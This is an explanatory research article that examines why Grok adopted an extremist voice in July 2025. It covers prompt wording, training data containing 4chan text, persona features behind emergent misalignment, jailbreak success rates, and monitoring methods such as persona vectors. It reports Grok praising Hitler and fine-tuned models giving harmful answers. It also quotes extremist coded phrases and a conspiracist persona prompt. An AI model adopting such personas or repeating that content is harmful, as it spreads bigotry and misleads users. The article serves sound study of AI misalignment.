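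A political label doesn't always move a model in the direction its author intended. When told to be "left-libertarian", three of the four smaller models moved to the right on economics, and Qwen2.5-7B moved by 2.8 points. One possible reason is that Americans usually associate "libertarian" with free markets. Descriptions of people also influenced answers without an added label. Those of people with business interests tended to produce answers further right than average, and those of people interested in history further left, although some of the descriptions contained political hints.

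The amount of political detail in a prompt also seems to matter. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares short political labels with fuller descriptions and finds that the fuller ones usually move larger models' answers further from the default. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test usually moved its answers slightly towards the centre. Questionnaires may therefore understate how far from the centre a chatbot's answers would be in an ordinary conversation.

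A one-sentence instruction can also change how a model relates ideas to each other. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to "Respond as an American conservative Republican" or gave it the liberal Democrat equivalent. They recorded the model's internal activity for 9,493 common words and measured where each word fell between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "good" and "bad". Without an instruction, the two measurements were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal instruction (a correlation of 0.75), while words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" under the conservative one (0.79).

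Kozlowski and colleagues found similar changes in seven other models. The differences between the two personas resembled the differences between simple word embeddings trained separately on liberal and conservative writing, with an average correlation of 0.64. The conservative persona also linked "hard", as opposed to "soft", more closely with "conservative", "strong" and "good". This hints that models associate a tough manner with conservative politics, but it appeared after an explicitly political instruction.

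The personas also changed which claims registered as true in the model's internal activity. The researchers trained detectors on this activity to separate true statements from false ones on uncontroversial subjects, then applied them to disputed claims. With no persona, the detectors classed most claims that liberals tend to endorse as true. With the conservative persona, the typical probability they gave these claims of being true fell well below 50%. If a tone did select a political persona, it might change how the model treats facts as well as its opinions, even when the model is given the same facts.

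These studies show how much a political persona can change. None of them shows that a request for irreverence would select one.

### Four instructions that people run together

Discussions of Grok often treat "edgy" as one quality, but developers who want an edgy chatbot may give it at least four different instructions.

**Be rude.** People of every political persuasion swear and insult one another, so rudeness is weak evidence of a speaker's politics. In the profanity experiment, the coarse speaker had some far-left opinions. Grok has sworn at users while giving accurate, apolitical answers. The evidence suggests that rudeness can bring hostility and some harmful advice, but not that it brings a particular ideology.

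Sarcasm features in GPT-4o caused harmful answers, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether those answers leaned left or right. Grok's early history suggests that a comic manner can coexist with liberal opinions. Musk promised a sarcastic chatbot, but he and his fans often complained that its answers were too "woke", according to The Decoder. *Grok Grok*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes xAI's failure to make the chatbot even balanced, "let alone 'based.'" One participant guessed that xAI had not really tried, reasoning that it is easy to make a model play a Republican. Because xAI changed Grok's training as well as its prompts over the years, this is only weak evidence about humour.

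An instruction to be sceptical of the media concerns evidence rather than tone. A model that discounts newspapers must rely on something else, and its conclusions may change even if it stays polite. The instruction also has political associations, since Republicans in the United States have long trusted the news media much less than Democrats have.

Grok provides some evidence, because its answers apparently moved right during the week in July when its prompt lacked the "politically incorrect" line. On 11 July, according to The Decoder, xAI told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. Grok's move to the right then sped up. On 8 July it had said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but with the new instructions it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said there were two. However, the 11 July prompt made more than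 one change.

An instruction to "be politically incorrect" indicates which opinions to express as well as how to express them. Swearing breaks a rule of manners that most people share, but political incorrectness breaks rules about what may be said on subjects such as race, sex and religion, and Americans mostly associate those rules with the left. Similarly, xAI's restored line about being willing to offend "people who are politically correct" singled out one group, unlike a comedian's willingness to offend everyone.

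The phrase "politically incorrect" may also affect a model through word association. Graham and colleagues found that models trained on right-wing economics were more likely to choose a right turn, a clockwise stir or the starboard side of a ship. If "right" can connect economics with steering, "politically incorrect" could connect a request for candour with the 4chan board of the same name. This is only a possibility, because nobody has traced such a connection in Grok.

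The direct evidence about the phrase "politically incorrect" is hard to interpret. With the 6 July prompt, Grok's answer to New York Times reporters was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, the reverse of its answer to X users in June. But PolitiFact reports that the same update also included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased, so either line could have changed the answer. In its tests, xAI did not identify the phrase as a cause of the 8 July posts. There appears to be no published test of "politically incorrect" or "based" as instructions across several companies' models.

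### An experiment that would decide it

Such a test would require fairly few resources. Researchers would give each model the same questions and fact sheet, and change only one instruction at a time.

| Instruction | Sample wording | What a consistent shift to the right would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | No request about manner | A starting point for each model |
| Rude | "Swear freely and be blunt." | Crudeness brings the politics |
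| Funny | "Be sarcastic and playful." | A comic manner brings the politics |
| Sceptical of the media | "Do not assume that news reports are accurate." | The politics comes from the treatment of sources |
| The disputed phrases | "Be politically incorrect." or "Be based." | The words bring the politics, if the plain version below has no such effect |
| The same idea in plain words | "State unpopular conclusions when the evidence supports them." | The idea of defying opinion brings the politics |
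| Opposite target | "Do not be afraid to offend conservatives." | Offensiveness leads right whoever the target is |

The test would need many wordings of each instruction. When Bernardelle and colleagues only rephrased their request, Mistral-7B's average position moved by about 1.6 points, and those of the other six models moved by between 0.3 and 0.9. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a method for finding the parts of a prompt that account for right-leaning output. It uses repeated runs and a classifier that labels each result left, centre or right. This method could show whether "politically incorrect" has an effect that its plain equivalent lacks.

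Researchers would also have to keep tone from affecting the scores. They could have another model restate each answer in plain prose, score only the restatements, and have people check a sample to make sure the opinions hadn't changed. They would still need the original answers to see whether the model had adopted the ironic extremist register, because a model could shift to the right politically without sounding like /pol/.

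The test should try each instruction with no thread, a far-right thread, a far-left thread and a thread on a harmless topic such as cooking. It would also help to include a prompt that names the community, as xAI's prompt for the "crazy conspiracist" named 4chan. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that one of the exposed prompts also told Grok to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. If even a prompt like that did not produce the register, the test would be too insensitive to show that the milder instructions don't produce it.

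If several companies' models moved right when told to be "politically incorrect", even in the cooking thread, but not when told to be rude or funny, the phrase would be causing the shift rather than the tone. If their opinions matched those in whichever thread they were answering, loosened restraint or mirroring would be a better explanation. If only Grok moved right, xAI's training would probably be the cause.

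## Which training text teaches the voice

If the phrase "politically incorrect" can bring out a far-right voice, the model must have learned that association from text. Posts from /pol/ and similar forums are the obvious candidates. Researchers can look for them in open corpora, which are large collections of training text that anyone can download, but the makers of the best-known chatbots do not publish their training text.

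### Audits of open corpora

Most open corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google made one such corpus, C4, by filtering a single snapshot of the archive. In 2023 The Washington Post ranked the sites in C4 with help from the Allen Institute for AI. The white supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th and 4chan only 484,297th, Gizmodo reports. Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens. C4 holds 156 billion tokens, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), so Kiwi Farms supplied about 62,000, the length of a short novel.

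4chan probably ranks so low because its threads disappear so quickly that a crawler passing only occasionally will miss most of them.

Hateful text can appear on any site, so a ranking of sites does not measure it. In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano ran three automatic detectors on a sample of Common Crawl. The detectors flagged between 4.0% and 6.4% of sites for hate speech, including some pornographic sites that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues applied a stricter test to 3 million web pages from three corpora. They had GPT-4o separate pages that promote hate or violence from pages that only discuss it, as a news report or a history lesson does.

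| Corpus | Pages promoting hate or violence | Pages discussing it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

These figures are rough. When Mendu and colleagues tested the method on 491 expert-labelled pages, it found only 61% of those promoting hate or violence. Neither audit counted ironic extremism separately, and a page of mock praise for Hitler could easily have been put in any category.

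Even a tiny share of the text can matter if it has a distinctive vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one document in 10,000 comes from an extremist forum, and that a certain phrase appears in a tenth of the forum's documents but in only one in 100,000 of the others. About half of the documents containing that phrase then come from the forum. A model trained on this corpus would rarely produce the forum's voice by default, but the phrase would be a strong cue for it. To find out whether "based" or "politically incorrect" works this way, researchers would have to count where those words appear, not just measure how much of a corpus is hateful.

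### Copies and commentary

A model can also learn the forum's language from other sites. According to Storybench's description of the Post's analysis, the 1,000 largest domains in C4 contribute only 8% of its tokens. The rest come from a huge number of smaller sites, any of which may quote, copy or imitate a forum.

Peeters, Tuters and colleagues found in *Travelling tokens* that racist and other extreme vocabulary from 4chan's /pol/ board later appeared in the comment section of Breitbart News, a right-wing site. Breitbart was among the 200 largest sources in C4, but C4 may not contain those comments, because many sites load comments separately from the article and crawlers often miss them. Still, the finding shows that blocking 4chan's address would not keep its vocabulary out of a corpus.

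Commentary may be an even larger source. In all three corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, pages discussing hate or violence outnumbered pages promoting it by at least six to one. Such pages often explain coded terms, as HuffPost did with 14 and 88 in its article on the Daily Stormer's style guide. A model could learn from journalism and meme encyclopedias which phrases belong to the far right, just as Britons learn from newspapers and novels what an upper-class accent stands for.

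Learning to write fluently in the voice probably takes more direct examples. GPT-4chan had plenty, and its style did not reveal that it was a bot. Mellor reports that users identified the bots by their empty posts. People on the board often post a picture with no text, and the model copied the missing text but could not add a picture.

### Closed corpora and posts from X

Anyone with enough computing power can search all of an open corpus. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text, which a Swiss project had prepared for training its own language model. They could then look up slurs and see the passages and web addresses where each slur appeared. Earlier audits relied on samples, which can easily miss a small cluster of extremist pages.

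Outsiders cannot do this for Grok, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They cannot do it for Llama, Qwen or Gemma either, because the developers let anyone download the models but do not release the pretraining text. We can still learn something about closed corpora from audits of open ones, because companies also rely on web crawls, but each company filters and supplements the crawl in its own way.

Posts from X are the best-known addition to Grok's training text. In August 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator took it to court, X agreed to suspend its use of certain posts by European users to train Grok. The case confirmed that X was using public posts for training, but did not reveal what share of Grok's training text they made up, whether xAI removed hateful ones, or whether popular posts counted for more.

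Posts on X could teach the ironic extremist style better than crawled pages do. They come in threads, so the training text contains the joke, the objection and the mocking reply in order. Some far-right users on X write in this style, and Grok is used to write posts there. But X also contains a lot of sport, celebrity gossip and left-wing sarcasm, and nobody has published a comparison of Grok trained with and without posts from X.

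### Political leanings in data and models

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the politics of several open corpora with the politics of the models trained on them. The study uses three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their training data is open and barely overlaps. Two language models classified sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two broke ties.

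Most documents were politically neutral. In the four corpora used before post-training, between 3.1% and 4.5% leaned left and between 1.4% and 2.2% leaned right. The imbalance was greater in OLMo 3's post-training data, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one in one dataset and more than four to one in another. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Many of the right-leaning documents were about ordinary conservative subjects such as taxes, gun laws and Christianity.

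The researchers then measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each corpus, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then divided by the total of both. They tested each model on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put six versions of each statement into 12 prompts and collected 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

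Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlations ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, a result that was not statistically significant, to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after its first stage of post-training.

Each of these correlations uses only eight points, one per issue, so a single unusual issue can change it a lot. Falcon's correlation was also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The seven pairings are not independent, since five involve versions of OLMo 3.

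The similarity of the corpora is a bigger difficulty. Their stances on the eight issues correlated at 0.96 on average, so a model trained on one would probably match the others almost as well. The result therefore fits the idea that models absorb the general politics of English-language web text, but it can hardly show that a particular company's choice of data made the difference. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a causal effect.

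For Grok, the study mainly makes it less likely that the model praised Hitler because it was expressing the average politics of its training text. If that were how models worked, an assistant trained on ordinary web text would lean mildly left, as most do. Praise for Hitler is so far from that average that something must have made a rare part of the training text much more influential than usual.

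### Features that carry the voice

Vetter, Kaczér, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to find that kind of text by first looking inside the models. Their University of Bonn study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. The harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the good advice produced almost no misalignment.

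Adapting OpenAI's method for comparing models, they listed the features that were more active in the misaligned copy than in the well-behaved one. Both copies had learned to talk about medicine or law, so any remaining difference should come from the harm in the training text. Most of the listed features had nothing obvious to do with morals. But in all four models, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity had become less active.

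The team selected 126 promising features and added each to a well-behaved model. About a fifth caused misalignment. The table lists the strongest feature, followed by several related to manner of speaking. Its rates are the highest the team reached while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

| Feature, as the researchers labelled it | Model | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% |
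| Propagandistic praise | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% |
| Sarcastic asides | Gemma 3 27B | 11.3% |
| Sarcastic praise | Gemma 2 9B | 10.4% |
| Exaggerated sarcastic praise | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4% |
| Irreverent parody voice | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% |

Randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect, averaging 0.2% or less in the three models for which the study reports figures, so not every disturbance makes a model misbehave. Subtracting the feature for exaggerated sarcastic praise from the Qwen model trained on bad legal advice cut its misalignment rate from 21% to 5%.

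Two of the Llama features closely resemble Grok's manner in July 2025. One responds to over-the-top praise and grandiose titles, and the other to irreverent humour in a mock-serious tone. Both made a polite model give harmful answers, but the study did not test whether those answers leaned towards the far right. Nobody has looked for the same features in Grok.

### From features to web pages

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the text that gave rise to the features. The models' real pretraining data is secret, so they instead used one million web documents from an open corpus, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. They ran these through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment.

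The top documents for the villain and domination features were concentrated in a few topics and included fan pages about fictional characters, dark role-play and first-person accounts of abuse. The top documents for the sarcasm features varied greatly in subject and genre, and shared only irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some sarcasm features, no topic supplied more than a tenth of the top 1,000 documents, which is a wide spread given that each topic made up about 4% of the collection.

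Across all the features, most of the top documents were blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, or descriptions of fictional characters, so models probably don't learn to sneer from any one website. If a developer removed every page of 4chan, the model would still learn sarcasm from film reviews, political columns and complaints about airlines. Forums like /pol/ may teach models to direct that sarcasm at particular targets, but these general sarcasm features would not show this.

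Vetter and colleagues stress that their corpus is only a proxy. They do not know whether any given document was in the models' training data, and a document that strongly activates a feature may have played no part in creating it. To prove that such documents helped create the feature, they would have had to pretrain models with and without them, which they could not afford.

### Why the same content can have different effects

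The researchers were able to fine-tune finished models on the documents. For three features, they filtered the 50,000 most relevant documents down to 1,000 and had a language model write a question that each document could answer. Another model removed leftover page elements such as share buttons but kept the human author's content and tone.

Training on this human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a Gemma 3 model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. Training on completely unedited documents worked even less well, and the models often answered with text resembling a web page. Yet the unedited documents had strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, so they affected the model's internal activity without giving it a harmful character.

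The team then had GPT-4o-mini use each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 reached a misalignment rate of 10.42%, with slightly under 10% of answers incoherent. Gemma 2 reached 10.83% on pairs based on documents the team had chosen using Gemma 3. With pairs based on random documents, Gemma 3 reached only 3.96%. The dark content therefore raised the misalignment rate, but only when it took the form of an assistant answering a user.

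The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs ties a character the model already learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, rather than creating a new one. An answer in which the assistant gives manipulative advice indicates that the assistant is a manipulative character. A document about a manipulative villain doesn't make that link, because it shows only that such people exist, which the model has already learned.

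The Bonn team cannot tell whether the dialogue format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. Two earlier cases suggest that models can learn hostility without machine-written text. Cima and colleagues' counterspeech model became much ruder after training on ordinary Reddit exchanges between people, and Kilcher's model learned its abuse from human posts. But both used far more text than the Bonn team, and Kilcher's base model, GPT-J, had no assistant character to displace. Rude replies are also a different outcome from broad misalignment.

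If the Bonn explanation is right, posts from X in Grok's pretraining could have taught it the ironic extremist voice without making Grok use it. Something else would have had to connect the voice to Grok's own role, such as post-training on edgy answers or an instruction describing Grok as "maximally based". The effect of the "politically incorrect" facts Musk requested would then depend more on how xAI used them than on their content. Turning them into model answers would be riskier than adding them to a huge body of web text.

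### What filters catch and miss

Developers could try to remove the voice from the training text. The easiest method is to filter out pages that contain forbidden words. When Google's engineers built the C4 dataset from Common Crawl, they dropped any page that contained a word on a public list of obscene terms. This works reasonably well for pornography. Mendu and colleagues found harmful sexual content on 2.2% of Common Crawl pages but only 0.5% of C4 pages. But for hate and violence, the share was no lower in C4 than in the unfiltered crawl.

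Coded writing explains some of that failure. Extremists can signal their views without a slur, as in "Every damn time", or without any words, as in a price of $14.88. Anglin's writers wanted to sound harmless to newcomers, and a word list detects even less than a newcomer would. Much of what extremists write is also unremarkable sentence by sentence. In a dataset used for *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), annotators labelled only 1,427 of 10,873 sentences from Stormfront (13%) as hateful.

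*Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that more than 97% of the racist and sexist posts it identified on 4chan were also openly toxic. Open abuse is therefore common on the site, but the figure doesn't show that coded hate is rare, because a classifier picked out the posts and classifiers find slurs more easily than hints.

Word lists also remove innocent text, because a page about preventing suicide may contain the same terms as a page encouraging it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al.) found that C4's list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, partly because it includes words for sexual orientation. A filter meant to reduce bigotry can leave a model with fewer examples of gay people describing their own lives.

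Searching for a whole claim has a similar weakness. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for "vaccines cause autism" in a corpus selected for educational value, the top results included a parenting site that rejected the claim and an Infowars page whose text was an Associated Press report on a court case. Neither the phrase nor the site's name reliably indicated a page's content.

Detectors work better when they are trained on material similar to what they will filter. *Feels Bad Man* (Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues, 2022) tested a model trained on a Facebook collection of hateful memes against memes from /pol/. The model caught 24% of the hateful ones, while detectors trained on memes from /pol/ caught at least 93%. A company that filters with a general-purpose detector may therefore miss most of what makes a particular forum distinctive.

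Current models can read this material far better. For *IRON-Meme* (2026), Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues collected 1,110 political memes, some originally from /pol/, and asked nine models who appeared in each one and whether it portrayed them in roles such as hero, villain, victim, fool or loser. They scored the models from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found.

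Google's Gemini 3.6 scored 93 at distinguishing the meme-maker's side from the side under attack and 64 at naming roles, compared with 65 and 21 for random guessing. On a sample of 214 memes, Gemini averaged 59, while five people without training in the task averaged 49. It tended to label every figure shown unflatteringly as a villain, and it sometimes gave a role to the wrong party. Telling it what a meme's template usually means made it slightly worse at identifying roles, apparently because people so often use familiar templates for new purposes.

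A filter built on such a model could detect that a cheerful joke casts Jews as villains, which no word list can do. It would need far more computing power than a word list to process trillions of words. It would also need a rule about what to remove, and people often disagree about what a meme means. The three trained annotators reached no majority on about a fifth of the 1,410 memes they labelled. The benchmark also did not cover whether a meme's maker was serious.

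### Adding 4chan to the training data

Developers filter toxic text out of training data on the assumption that a model is safer if it has seen less of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained a series of models with 1 billion parameters, keeping the amount of C4 text constant and adding posts from the archive of 4chan's /pol/ board to make up 0% to 25% of the total.

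Their reasoning concerned how a model stores concepts. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. Li and colleagues measured a feature's entanglement as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

where *v*ᵢ is the direction of the feature and *v*ⱼ ranges over the directions of all the others. Each direction has length 1, so the value is near 1 when the feature almost coincides with another and near 0 when it stands apart from all of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was badly entangled, and became less so as examples were added. If toxicity is a rare concept in clean data, then subtracting it may disturb unrelated abilities. With more examples, the model might learn a cleaner direction that is easier to subtract.

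The results mostly matched this prediction. The table shows average toxicity on a set of prompts about minority groups, rated by Perspective from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
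| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic, although fine-tuning on good answers made little difference. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and toxicity began to rise again above that level. The 4chan text alone did not protect against deliberate attacks. Automated jailbreak prompts succeeded 82% of the time against the 4chan model and 80% against the clean one. The 4chan model did better only with strong steering, when the prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against it and 46% against the clean model.

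This is good evidence against removing every trace of toxic text, at least for a developer who then trains the model to be civil. But the experiment used very small models and a far higher proportion of 4chan text than any web crawl contains. It also relied on Perspective, which measures rudeness rather than bigotry.

The finding may be less reassuring for a developer who wants an irreverent chatbot, because if a model has a clean direction for toxic speech, an instruction could presumably push it along that direction as easily as away from it. The untreated 4chan model was the most toxic in the table, and a company that asks its chatbot to offend people is undoing some of the treatment. Li and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

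O'Brien and colleagues had success with a more selective change to pretraining. They removed text about dangerous biology and found that it was hard to train the missing knowledge back in later, but their models could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt. By analogy, a model trained without text from /pol/ might still pick up its phrases from an X thread in its prompt.

Tice and colleagues varied how much the pretraining text said about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models more likely to choose harmful actions, and extra documents about well-behaved AI made them less likely to. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. Many articles about a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" have appeared online since July 2025, and developers who crawl the web for training text will have collected them. Nobody has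 yet measured whether those articles make later chatbots more likely to behave the same way.

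## How an assistant can be irreverent without the extremist voice

Trying to fix the extremist voice can also help show what caused it. If new wording in the prompt stops the voice, the old wording was probably part of the cause, but if the voice persists whatever the prompt, the cause probably lies in training. xAI changed so many things in July 2025 that we can learn less from its repair than we otherwise could, but researchers have tried several remedies separately on other models.

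### The wording of the instruction

xAI's line about political incorrectness soon returned with a stricter condition. The table compares the later wording, taken from *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of Grok 4's prompt, with the two sets of instructions that Grok was probably running on when it praised Hitler.

| Subject | Lines published on 6 July | Restored block, 7–8 July | Grok 4 prompt, mid-July |
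|---|---|---|---|
| Giving offence | Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims | Be "maximally based"; do not fear offending the politically correct | Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims |
| Evidence | Claims must be well substantiated | Do not defer blindly to authority or media | Claims need empirical evidence, not anecdotes |
| Other people's views | Assume media viewpoints are biased | Reflect the tone of the post | Assume viewpoints from the media and X users are biased |
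| Grok's identity | No new line | Keep to "truth-seeking and neutrality" | Do not take it from search results |

The demand for empirical evidence addresses Grok's use of "every damn time", an anecdotal generalisation from surnames the speaker has noticed. But the requirement works only if the model judges evidence soundly, and a model that had already adopted a far-right character might count its "patterns" as data. The line about X users may matter more, because xAI had gone from telling Grok to reflect the tone of a post to telling it to assume that the poster was biased.

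Nobody has reported a repeat of the July episode since the phrase returned. Grok answers so many posts, often from people trying to provoke it, that people would almost certainly have noticed an effect as strong as July's. The phrase is therefore not enough to cause such an episode when combined with these conditions and Grok 4's training. It may still have contributed in July, when the other instructions were different and the model may have been too. It could also shift answers about race or crime without producing anything newsworthy.

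It is unclear how long xAI kept the phrase. xAI has a public repository for the prompts of its chat assistant and its bot on X, but in July 2025 it was updating the files by hand. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. The repository is therefore weak evidence of Grok's current instructions.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt matching two of the three lines xAI blamed, one about offending people who are politically correct and one about reflecting a post's tone. They then asked the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. The prompt did not cause misalignment in GPT-4.1 or in a copy fine-tuned on secure code. This supports the critics who doubted that a prompt alone could turn a well-trained assistant into a Nazi. However,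 the questions came without a thread, so the model had no hostile tone to reflect.

### A fuller character

If persona selection is right, a short instruction is risky because the model has to fill in most of the character itself, and it does so with stereotypes. One novelist gave a model only 300 words to work from, and the half-French character brought up wine and cheese. After the novelist put the whole story in the prompt, the model answered in character even on subjects far from the story.

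The restored block contained very little description of Grok, and much of it fits the stereotype of a far-right internet user. The novelist tried lines from the block on a version of Llama 3.1 without assistant training, along with sample conversations based on replies to Musk's request for "politically incorrect" facts. The model reproduced Grok's answers about Hitler and Cindy Steinberg. But much of the politics came from the sample conversations, so this informal experiment does not show what the block would have done alone.

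Describing the comedian in detail should make the extremist voice less likely. In the earlier Bayes' theorem example, which used invented numbers, the extremist forum poster had a probability of 81% and the comedian 10% after the instruction and a hostile thread. Suppose the developer adds a page about a comedian who mocks the powerful, admits mistakes and doesn't find anyone's ancestry funny. If that page is 100 times as likely to introduce the comedian as the poster, and ten times as likely to introduce the comedian as the assistant or the scholar, the comedian's probability rises to about 85% and the poster's falls to 7%.

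The added detail has to make an extremist persona unlikely. xAI also described its "crazy conspiracist" in detail, but the details included a 4chan habit. A company can also teach the character in post-training, using examples by writers who know the kind of humour it wants. That would cost far more than adding a paragraph to a prompt, but the model should be less likely to drop the character in a hostile thread.

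Other companies' sarcastic modes are somewhat encouraging. OpenAI added a "Cynic" personality to ChatGPT in August 2025, and it does not seem to have caused a public episode like Grok's. However, ChatGPT mostly talks to one person in private, without a crowd of trolls joining in. There also seems to be no published comparison of the Cynic's politics with those of the default personality.

OpenAI's written policy now separates tone from opinion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec dropped most of its detailed style rules and lets the model adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Under this policy, a request for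 sarcasm should change the tone of an answer but not its politics. The February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also ruled out hateful content aimed at protected groups.

These documents set out what OpenAI wants but do not show that the separation works. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

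Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the revised spec relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI had removed material about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity as part of its "style guidance", and Mowshowitz replies that loving humanity is not a style. Persona selection gives this objection some force, because a rule against hateful content limits what an irreverent character may joke about, but fondness for people also affects which jokes it thinks of.

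### Retraining on good examples

If training has given a model a bad character, more training may remove it. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

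By the end of the retraining, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to their original levels on a wider set of tests. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. They warn that light fine-tuning may not fix problems other than this type of emergent misalignment.

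Dubiński and colleagues found that even a much longer repair could leave some misalignment. They retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original training on code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. For a chatbot on X, a thread that resembles the posts it was trained on might have a similar effect.

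### Persona vectors

Developers would like to notice a change of character before users do. Chen and colleagues designed persona vectors partly for this purpose. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Software uses the description to get answers that show the trait and answers that do not, records the model's internal activity *h* for both groups, and subtracts one average from the other:

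*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without the trait)

To monitor a conversation, the developer measures how far the model's current activity points in that direction:

score = *h* · *v* / |*v*|

A rising score suggests that the model is moving towards the trait. Subtracting *v* steers the model away from it.

Chen and colleagues found that a score taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, correlated strongly with how much of the trait appeared in its answer. The score was better at distinguishing very different prompts than at detecting subtle changes.

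A feature's activity can give an even earlier warning, during training. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of a training set was bad. The standard questions showed no misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

A developer of an irreverent chatbot would need to choose carefully which answers to compare. If the developer compares rude, bigoted answers with polite, fair ones, the vector will combine rudeness with bigotry, and the monitor will raise an alarm whenever the chatbot swears. Comparing bigoted jokes with equally rude jokes that are not bigoted should isolate the bigotry. This would also test whether the model links tone with politics. If the two kinds of joke proved hard to separate inside the model, a request for rudeness would be more likely to produce bigotry too.

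### Inoculation prompting

Training text often combines a trait the developer wants with one they don't. Posts from X, for instance, may be both witty and bigoted. Inoculation prompting is a way to teach a model the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

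Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model ordinarily learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it still learned to use capitals but replied in English afterwards. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

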